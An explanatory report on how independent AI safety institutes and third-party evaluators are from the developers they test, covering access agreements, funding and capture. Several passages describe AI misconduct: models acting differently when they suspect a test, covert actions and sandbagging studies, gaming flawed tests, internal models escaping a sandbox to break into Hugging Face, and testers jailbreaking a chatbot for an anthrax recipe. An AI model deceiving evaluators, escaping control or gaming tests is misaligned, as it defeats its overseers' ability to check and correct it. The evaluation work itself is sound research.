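# How independent are AI safety institutes and third-party evaluators of the companies they test?

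## The evaluators, and what independence and capture mean

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Outside evaluators test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for any tendency to act against the wishes of the people running them. Some evaluators are government bodies, most of them called AI safety institutes, and others are non-profits or commercial firms. Ministers, journalists and customers rely on the evaluators' findings because few of them could run the tests themselves.

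The company being tested owns the model, so evaluators usually need permission to use it. The company may also provide the evaluator with money, free computing power or former staff, or have a say in what the evaluator publishes. The question here is whether any of this biases the results.

### The bodies

Britain founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information between governments, companies and the public. The paper also states that the institute is not a regulator. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026 the Prime Minister moved it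 to the centre of government and divided the science department's functions among other ministries, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute still cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on the companies' goodwill.

The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). By late October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its work came out under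 the name CAISI, which is still the more convenient one. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives its official role as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of the British budget.

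METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It wants to know whether developers are on track to lose control of them. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations fund its work, and none come from AI companies. Apollo Research, in London, looks for scheming, researchers' term for a model deceiving its overseers to pursue a goal of its own. SecureBio is an American non-profit that works against engineered pandemics and tests how much practical help a model could give someone working with dangerous viruses.

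Commercial firms are now entering the field. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Faculty, a British AI company, alongside Apollo as part of a growing assurance industry, which checks AI systems for people who need to rely on them. They cite projections as high as $276 billion for the global market by 2030, though forecasts for such a young industry are uncertain. In October 2026 Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks, DualChem, through a partnership with the American institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale became known for selling training data to AI developers, one of which, Meta, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. A firm in that position can write a good chemistry test, but it is less clear whether outsiders should trust its assessments of Meta's models.

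### From hand-over to system card

In the British founding paper, an evaluation is a thorough assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties: how it could help a criminal, what harm it might do to society, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it might escape human control. A pre-deployment evaluation happens before the public can use the model.

An evaluation starts with an access agreement, which sets the terms on which the evaluator may use an unreleased model. The developer then gives the testers access, usually through its own servers, so that the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay with the company. The choice of version matters because a finished product refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. For this reason, developers frequently give the American institute versions with reduced or missing safeguards,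 according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

Testing a model's abilities is different from testing its safeguards. To measure ability, testers set the model a task and see how far it gets. The British institute, for example, had Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. To measure safeguards, testers try to get past them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four testers asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. Getting hacking tips from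 OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model took about six hours.

The testers then report their findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. When the developer releases the model, it publishes a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, often with a summary of outside evaluators' findings. The evaluator may also publish its own account. The developer retains control over the release decision throughout.

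A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one shows only that a particular team failed to get through a particular version in the days it had. The founding paper acknowledged this limit and ruled out ever designating a system "safe". So when a developer announces that the British institute tested its model, that means only that a test took place, not that the institute certified the model as safe.

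An audit, by contrast, checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information the public cannot see. Suppose a developer has promised to keep any model that could help build a biological weapon behind specific protections. An evaluator would test the model with questions, while an auditor would check the records to see whether customers got the same version the evaluator tested, whether the protections were running, and whether a manager waived them in the week before launch. The British institute's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, according to The New York Times, and skill at testing would not make up for that in an audit.

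British ministers have begun to use the term "AI verification" for a similar idea. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes it as checking whether claims about how developers built and tested their systems stand up to scrutiny. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers over model access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims as separate gaps. It is right to separate them, because a state could compel access to models and still have nobody checking developers' accounts of their own conduct.

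### Independence, competence, authority

Accountants have debated independence for longer than people in AI have, and their terms apply well to AI evaluators. The accounting profession's international ethics code distinguishes two kinds. Independence in fact, which the code calls independence of mind, means that nothing compromises the auditor's professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that the auditor avoids circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that this judgement had been compromised.

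Independence in fact and independence in appearance do not always go together. A tester who holds shares in a developer may still write a scathing report on it, while a tester with no financial tie may soften a report in the hope of a job there next year. Outsiders can inspect shareholdings and contracts but not a tester's state of mind, so rule-makers mostly regulate appearance and hope that independence in fact will follow.

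An evaluator can also be independent of one party but not another. A government institute may have no obligations to developers but still depend heavily on the ministers above it. ABC News reports that officials at the American institute were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which worries critics for reasons unrelated to developers' money.

Independence is distinct from competence and authority, though people often use "independent" as general praise for an evaluator and confuse the three. A developer's own safety team may be the most competent group in the world on its model but has no independence, while a panel of academics with no access to the model is independent but has little competence or authority. The British institute has shown competence by finding major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, but it has no authority. It relies on voluntary cooperation,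 which, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, guarantees neither access to new models nor any action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's.

Evaluators also tend to get their expertise from the parties they most want to be independent of, and better rules will only partly solve this problem. The people who know most about advanced models have generally worked for developers, and those who know most about weapons work for the state. The founding paper argued that only governments can run evaluations touching national security, because the knowledge involved is so sensitive.

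### How capture works

Capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. It may involve corruption, but need not.

The classic statement of regulatory capture is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at Chicago, treated regulation as a good that politicians supply and industries acquire. An industry seeks four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products, and help in fixing prices. In return, it offers votes and money. It usually prevails over the public because each firm has a lot at stake and organises accordingly, while each citizen loses a little and has no reason to study the matter. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and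 where railways had less to fear from trucks because they hauled over longer distances.

Stigler's theory needs some adjusting for evaluators, who can't grant licences or set prices. They can offer a developer credibility, and perhaps give legislators a reason to leave the industry alone. Expensive testing requirements could also be a barrier to entry. The theory implies that a developer would favour an evaluator that is respected but weak, or one whose demands burden its rivals most.

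In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak asked why financial regulators so often agreed with the banks before the 2008 crash, even though nobody had paid them to. He proposed that regulators adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status), and people they know and will meet again (relationships). He thought these pressures were strongest where the questions are complicated and the evidence is inconclusive, because regulators then have to rely on people they trust.

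That describes AI testing fairly well. The New York Times calls the British institute "staffed by alumni from OpenAI and Google". This shared background need not make evaluators lenient. Many people at both the companies and the evaluators believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and this belief may affect which dangers evaluators look for more than how severely they judge them.

Other accounts of capture focus on information. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) modelled a legislature that relies on an agency to learn about a firm. The agency sometimes finds hard evidence, which it can hide but cannot forge. The firm gains *R* if the evidence stays hidden. Favours lose value on the way to the agency, so each unit the agency receives costs the firm 1 + *λ*. The firm will therefore offer at most *R*/(1 + *λ*) for the agency's silence, and the legislature must make disclosure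 worth at least that much to the agency. An evaluator with a bad finding just before a launch is in the agency's position. *R* may be very large, and the evaluator often gains nothing by publishing, or loses access next time.

A firm can capture an overseer by controlling the information it receives, without offering any favours. Wendy Wagner (2010), writing on American administrative law, described firms burying agencies in so much technical material that only insiders could follow the argument. A developer can also do the opposite and show an evaluator very little. In both cases, even an honest evaluator bases its conclusions on information the developer selected.

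### Telling capture from agreement

An evaluator and a developer may agree because the developer is right. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser must say what the public interest required, show that decisions moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry acted to cause that shift. Without the first step, the charge is only a disagreement about policy. The third step is too strict for Kwak's cases, where capture can happen without anyone intending it, but it guards against seeing corruption in every friendly relationship.

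Much of the evidence people cite is consistent with either independence or capture. ABC News reports that OpenAI urged policymakers to give the American institute more money and support. A company would do that whether it wanted competent oversight or a grateful overseer.

A reassuring report is also poor evidence about the body that wrote it, because an honest evaluator and a captured one could write identical reports. In an invented example, a reader initially thinks a model has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. An honest evaluator writes reassuring reports about 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, while a captured evaluator writes them about 90 per cent of safe models and 80 per cent of unsafe ones. After reading a reassuring report, the reader should put the chance that the model is safe at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent, if the evaluator is honest. If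 the evaluator is captured, the chance is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent, which is only slightly higher than before.

Comparing evaluations helps distinguish capture from honest error. If a second team with no ties to the developer tests the same version of a model and gets worse results, something other than the model explains the gap. A captured evaluator's mistakes will tend to favour the developer, rather than falling on both sides of the truth as honest mistakes should. An evaluator also invites suspicion if it softens a judgement between the draft the developer saw and the published text without new data to account for the change, or if it goes easier on the companies it depends on than on others.

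The strongest evidence of an evaluator's independence is a finding that harms a developer's interests. The British institute has a record of breaking every leading model's safeguards, which rules out the crudest kind of capture. But a developer benefits from a private report that gives it time to fix the fault. A published finding that a launch should be delayed would be much stronger evidence.

### Six questions to put to any evaluation

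1. Who grants access? Find out which version of the model the evaluator saw, for how long and how deeply, and who could have ended the arrangement.
2. Who pays? Count free computing and model use as well as fees, and ask what share of the evaluator's income one client provides.
3. Who does the work? Look at where the testers came from, what they own, and where they are likely to go next.
4. Who controls the report? A developer's right to correct errors or remove dangerous detail is a smaller thing than a right to cut conclusions or stop publication.
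5. What does the sponsor government want? A state may be after safety, a domestic industry, an advantage over a rival country, or all of them at once.
6. What follows a bad finding? Ask whether anyone has to fix the fault, delay the release or tell the public, and what happens to the evaluator if it insists.

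## Checking who grants access, how deep it goes and who can end it

The British and American institutes test unreleased models because developers have agreed to let them. The wording of those agreements determines whether a company that stops cooperating has broken a promise.

### What developers promised Britain

The British arrangement goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Rishi Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen the "privileged access" Britain already had.

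The text participants issued the same day is much weaker. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. They acknowledged that new models need rigorous testing before and after deployment, and the governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders do this testing. No company committed to supplying a particular model by a particular date, so a developer could have given Britain no access before its next launch without breaching the text.

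According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared models with the British institute before deployment, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, reported that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access the British institute requested. It named Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that had promised access, whereas Politico included Meta among those that had failed to provide it. Close observers had no published promise to consult, and they disagreed about which companies had made one. The reports are good evidence that access was patchy in early 2024, but much weaker evidence that any company broke an agreement.

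Access then improved. By early 2025 the institute (AISI) was reporting several pre-deployment tests in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The British government has since signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which, according to AISI, include commitments to work with the institute. AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications. A 2026 article from CEPA, a think tank, listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having agreed to share models before deployment. (The article's author holds a Google policy fellowship.) When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, AISI was the only body outside the United States that it allowed to assess the model.

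A commitment to work with AISI is firmer than anything in the Bletchley text, but it does not specify which models AISI will have access to, or for how long. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

### When did Google share Gemini 2.5 Pro?

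Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free, but published no safety results that day. A timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns against rapid AI development, records what followed. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said the model had no safety report because the release was experimental. On 9 April the company did not answer direct questions from Fortune about whether AISI had been involved. The first model card, Google's name for a system card, appeared 22 days after release, according to TIME. A fuller version on 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them.

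In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed at the Seoul summit in 2024. Google replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). It also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March.

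Both of Google's statements can be true if the experimental release counts as part of development and not as the launch. The parliamentarians wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. Their definition is better for safety testing, because the "experimental" label would not have deterred someone seeking help with a weapon. Within days of releasing the model, Google had offered it to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

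It is less clear that sharing the model late broke the Seoul commitments. Signatories had promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to explain whether and how outside bodies such as government institutes took part in testing. Google's record on this disclosure was poor, but the promise, as reported, did not give AISI a right to see the model first.

The government had little to enforce in either case. In July, the minister Feryal Clark was asked in Parliament to assess Google's compliance. Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and pointed to AISI's continuing discussions with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). The letter's most practical request was for Google to name its outside testers for each release and give the exact dates of their work. Those dates matter in any system card because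 "tested by AISI" can describe a test that began after the public already had the model.

### What is public about the American agreements

According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both. A spokesperson described the two partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 5 May 2026, the institute, now called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

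Under the terms outlined in NIST's announcement, the government may evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the companies. Testing can take place in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part. The agreements also provide for information sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so a developer appears to be free to leave its product unchanged after a bad result.

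The announcement is silent on most of what a sceptical reader would want to know:

- which models an agreement covers, and how long before release CAISI gets them
- whether testers can examine a model's internal workings
- who decides what CAISI may publish
- how long the agreement lasts, and how much notice a company must give to leave
- what happens if a company withholds a model

Outsiders also cannot tell what the renegotiation changed, including whether evaluators now have more access or less. NIST said the renegotiation was meant to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The episode shows that a change of government can lead to an access agreement being renegotiated, even when neither the models nor the evaluators' needs have changed.

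Nothing public obliges a developer to keep cooperating. Governments generally use a memorandum of understanding to record intentions that no court will enforce. Political pressure may do more to keep companies involved. Axios notes that the May agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release. A company facing that possibility has good reason to keep a voluntary scheme going. Cooperation could therefore weaken once the threat fades.

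Private evaluators can't threaten developers with legislation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes many supposedly external assessments as hybrids, in which the developer picks the assessor and defines the scope. METR has accepted a "silent exit", which lets a developer leave an assessment before publication without anyone being told.

### What each level of access can support

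Two evaluators can both report "pre-deployment access" to a model when one could only prompt it and the other could inspect its internal workings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary, partly to fill a gap in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper distinguishes black-box access, where testers see only what the model writes, from white-box access, where they can examine and alter its internal workings, with grey-box access in between. It treats information about the model and time to test it as separate matters, because an evaluator can have plenty of one and almost none of the other.

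Testers who see only a model's answers can prove that a danger exists, but a failed attack is especially hard to interpret because they can try only a tiny share of possible prompts. They may also be wrong about what they are testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists some practical problems: providers substitute weaker versions of a model without notice when their servers are busy, severely limit the number of queries, or update the model partway through testing, which invalidates earlier results. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the version an institute tests has little bearing on the one released to the public.

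Testing a version without safety training, which researchers call "helpful-only", removes much of the ambiguity about whether a model that refuses a task could do it. AISI considers it essential to have access to both this version and the one the developer intends to release, and to be able to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off. Tests of the helpful-only version can reveal dangerous abilities that only weak safeguards block in the public product, but they do not by themselves show that the public product is dangerous. AISI also asks to fine-tune models, which means training them further on its own examples, because this can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

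Reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, can completely change what a result means. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test), it told the model that high scores might lead the company to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the comparison samples. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents the result as reassuring, but with a reason for caution. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed that reason. METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning traces for OpenAI's evaluations since GPT-5.

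The case for giving testers more than a model's written output is that the model may leave out things that influence its behaviour. Grey-box access might include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which make measurements less noisy. White-box access also lets testers see and change the activations, the numbers passing through the network as it works. They can look for signs of deception that don't appear in the text, or suppress an internal signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Methods for interpreting activations are still immature, though, so finding no signs of deception does not rule it out.

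To audit a company's own conduct, evaluators also need access to its documents, logs and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give outsiders roughly the access of an employee, usually inside the developer's offices. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Questioning the model from outside would not have tested those systems. The evaluator found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

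Working on site does not guarantee full access, however. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which some of its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

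The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to it, but a company can generally withdraw a unilateral commitment on its own too. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want terms agreed in advance that would give evaluators the same access as employees doing similar work and require developers to explain any refusal. This last requirement is modest but useful, because an evaluator can publish the refusal and readers can judge the reason.

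### How long the testers had

The time evaluators get with a model is the easiest limit on their access for an outsider to check, if someone publishes it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that it ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AISI's own account of its methods gives a rough idea of what fits into a week. It sorts its work into tiers:

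| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Adds manual work to draw out abilities, new attack strategies and some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Adds full expert probing and sometimes trials with human participants | Several weeks |

By this standard, a few days allow for little beyond automated tests, and AISI warns against making strong claims based on those alone. The tiers predate the name change, and better tools have probably shortened some of the work. A short test can evidently find something serious. According to CEPA, AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week, including a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

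Evaluators can save time by preparing before the model arrives, as AISI does by writing its tests, scoring rules and a draft of the report. This also helps independence, because an evaluator that has already fixed its methods will find it harder to soften them after seeing the results. AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" version of the model. That would reduce the time pressure before a launch, but nobody has yet settled how similar the proxy must be to the released model.

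Evaluators need enough computing power as well as enough days to test a model. When AISI raised the budget for its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget tested. OpenAI rightly advises in its guidance that such a score be reported as a lower bound. A report that a model "could not complete the attack" should therefore add "within this budget".

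### Models that recognise a test

More time does not help if the model notices the test and changes its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that this problem has made black-box testing unreliable for one class of risk, the loss of human control over AI. A deceptive model that recognised the test could behave well until release.

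The best evidence comes from an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning as it worked. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, they could conclude that believing it was being tested caused the model to behave better. They could not have run this experiment through an ordinary connection that returns only the model's answers.

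Reading the reasoning may not be enough either. In 6.5 per cent of cases, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model suspected a test but did not mention it. The model mentioned such a suspicion in only 0.8 per cent. Using a different technique, which translates internal activity into words, the company found unspoken signs of awareness 16 per cent of the time. The 6.5 and 16 per cent figures are not directly comparable, but both suggest that an evaluator who relies on what the model writes will miss many cases in which it suspects a test.

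Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume models are always aware that they are being tested. It wants evaluators to have access, at a minimum, to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer has found a way to reduce a model's awareness of tests internally, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent control. It also proposes that outside evaluators get any form of access that the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

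Apollo has an interest in this argument because deeper access would make its work more valuable. But much of the evidence comes from the developers, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The argument is strongest for tests of how a model tends to behave. It is weaker for tests of safeguards, where a successful attack counts whether or not the model detected the test. One weakness of the parity rule is that it gives outsiders no more access than the company's internal team has chosen to use, so a developer that never examines activations would not have to let outsiders examine them. An evaluator would also need a reliable account of what the internal team did.

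### What it costs to lose access

An evaluator that depends on permission has something to lose by annoying the company that gives it. A simple model shows how much. Suppose an evaluator values each future round of access at 10, in whatever units it cares about, and discounts each successive round by a factor of 0.8 because the future is uncertain. The access it hopes to keep is then worth

10 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 10 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 40.

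Now suppose that publishing an unwelcome finding carries a 25 per cent chance that the developer will permanently exclude the evaluator. The expected loss from publishing is 0.25 × 40 = 10, as much as a whole round of access is worth. A conscientious evaluator will still publish a grave finding, but could easily decide that a worrying but uncertain one is not worth that loss.

Caring about the long term makes the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stake rises to 90 and the loss from speaking out rises to 22.5. A committed evaluator that hopes to test models for decades has more to lose by speaking out than one that expects to close next year.

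If access is guaranteed, the developer cannot exclude the evaluator, so the expected loss from speaking out is zero, however much the evaluator values access. A partial guarantee reduces the loss in proportion to the value of the access it secures. If a contract secures the next three rounds whatever the evaluator publishes, only later rounds are at risk. Those are worth about 20.5 today, so the expected loss falls from 10 to about 5.

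The model leaves out what the developer loses by excluding an evaluator. A company that drops a respected evaluator loses a credible name on its system cards and leads people to ask what it is hiding. If that name is worth 6 a round to the developer, and the developer discounts the future in the same way, exclusion loses it 24, which makes sense only if it expects future findings to hurt it by more than that. A famous evaluator therefore faces a risk lower than 25 per cent, and an obscure one probably faces a higher risk.

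This restraint works only if people notice the exclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessment without naming the assessors, so outsiders would not notice if one were excluded. Naming the testers with every release would therefore protect evaluators as well as inform the public.

The case of Claude Mythos is weak evidence that evaluators can safely be candid. AISI published an alarming assessment of a model it had seen by permission, but Anthropic had itself declared the model too dangerous to release, so the finding supported the company's position.

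The model is also too simple because it treats access as something an evaluator either has or lacks. A displeased developer has milder options than ending access, such as sending the next model a week late, withholding the reasoning traces, or answering emails more slowly. These are hard to prove deliberate because the developer can blame its workload. A guarantee that promises only "access" would permit all of them, so it has to specify the version, the depth and the number of days. Even that would not help an evaluator that relies on the developer for its income, or whose staff hope to work there.

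### Why developers set limits, and what might satisfy them

Developers set out their general position in an August 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The report describes three uses for outside assessors: checking the company's own tests, applying different methods, and supplying expertise the company lacks. Developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them, based on what the developers think is most useful, and the Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". The Forum also says that "sufficiently independent" staff inside a company can carry out open-ended assessments, which it otherwise treats as work for outsiders. Under that reading, a developer could meet an expectation of third-party testing using only its own staff.

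OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 is more technical and more useful to evaluators. In it, the company asks them to state what claim a test supports and to describe the "harness", meaning the tools, memory and instructions a model works with. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. OpenAI also asks evaluators to check for cheating. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

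Most of this advice would make tests harder on OpenAI's models. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool, which should reduce the risk of underestimating what users can do. Still, OpenAI is shaping the tests of its own models. When AISI found a technique that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, it confirmed the result on malicious requests that OpenAI had provided. This doesn't weaken the finding, because the attack succeeded, but if it had failed, readers would have needed to know who chose the requests.

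Developers have serious reasons for limiting access. Even narrow access can expose trade secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A thief who stole an evaluator's login to a helpful-only model would have a capable assistant that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Each arrangement also takes up the time of engineers and security staff, often in the weeks before a launch. With embedded assessments, developers also worry that outsiders will come across something embarrassing or unlawful, though the public has less reason to sympathise with that concern.

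For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and rated the security risks of each kind of access. They did the work at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, with Google's support. They rated permission to alter a model's internal workings as the most dangerous, because an intruder could plant a hidden fault or remove the safeguards. Ordinary queries were among the least dangerous, though someone could still use the answers to train an imitation. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are judgements, but the ratings undermine any blanket refusal of access, since a developer worried about tampering can let evaluators read activations without letting them change anything.

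Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose remedies that are mostly familiar from other sensitive work. Developers can vet evaluators' staff, issue credentials that expire automatically, and keep the model in an environment from which nobody can export data. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy what they hold when the evaluation ends. To reduce the burden on engineers, the researchers suggest having one staff member coordinate the work and adopting common standards, which would avoid negotiating each agreement from scratch.

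Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review the pattern of their queries. This is a sensible precaution against theft, but it also lets developers see the test questions. A developer could then train its next model on them, deliberately or carelessly, and that model's scores would mean very little. AISI therefore asks for guarantees that developers will not log its work.

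Secure enclaves might satisfy both developers and evaluators. An enclave is a sealed area of a computer that runs a calculation without exposing its contents, even to the machine's owner. The developer would load the model, the evaluator would load its questions, and only the agreed results would come out, so the evaluator could not copy the weights and the developer could not read the test. The technology is not yet ready for routine use at this scale. Charnock and colleagues note that such tools need to become more efficient on very large computations, and that enclaves still require all the parties to be online at once. Until the technology is ready, the developer and evaluator have to agree by contract on the protections an enclave would build in, including who may read the logs and how soon they must delete them.

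## Checking who pays the evaluator

An evaluator with guaranteed access can still depend on a developer for its income. Testing advanced models takes a lot of computing power, as well as specialists whom developers also want to hire. Evaluators pay for this in quite different ways, and most can give a respectable reason for their choice.

### Donations, fees and mixtures of the two

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR argues independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising and helps keep its findings accurate.

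METR's rules used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to gifts from individual employees of developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It listed this among its conflicting incentives. It now refuses donations made "by or at the direction of" those employees, which also stops an employee from routing a gift through somebody else's fund. Refusing money can make hiring harder. METR recruits people who might otherwise work for developers, and it said in the post that fundraising was one of the limits on how many it could hire.

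Apollo charges the companies it tests. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should follow the example of larger, established industries, in which clients pay for professional work. Apollo generally asks for fair market value, refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test. Without the ban on grants and investments, a developer could pay a modest fee for an evaluation and reward the evaluator with a large research grant. Fair market value is harder to determine, because evaluations have few buyers and sellers. Outsiders could judge the price better if Apollo published it.

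SecureBio asks some for-profit clients to cover the costs of an assessment, takes nothing for other engagements, and discloses which arrangement applied in every public report. It follows a standard called AEF-1, which it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Readers can use the payment disclosures to make a crude check of whether SecureBio's unpaid reports are consistently harsher than its paid ones, a difference that would need explaining.

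AVERI promotes audits and works on standards for them but does not carry them out. According to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and would benefit if audits became routine. AVERI also accepts gifts from current and former non-executive employees of developers, which METR now refuses. Its founder, Miles Brundage, says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right, and such gifts are less of a problem for AVERI than for METR because AVERI doesn't judge particular models. But its donors' interests still matter because standards determine how demanding an audit is.

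### The public purse

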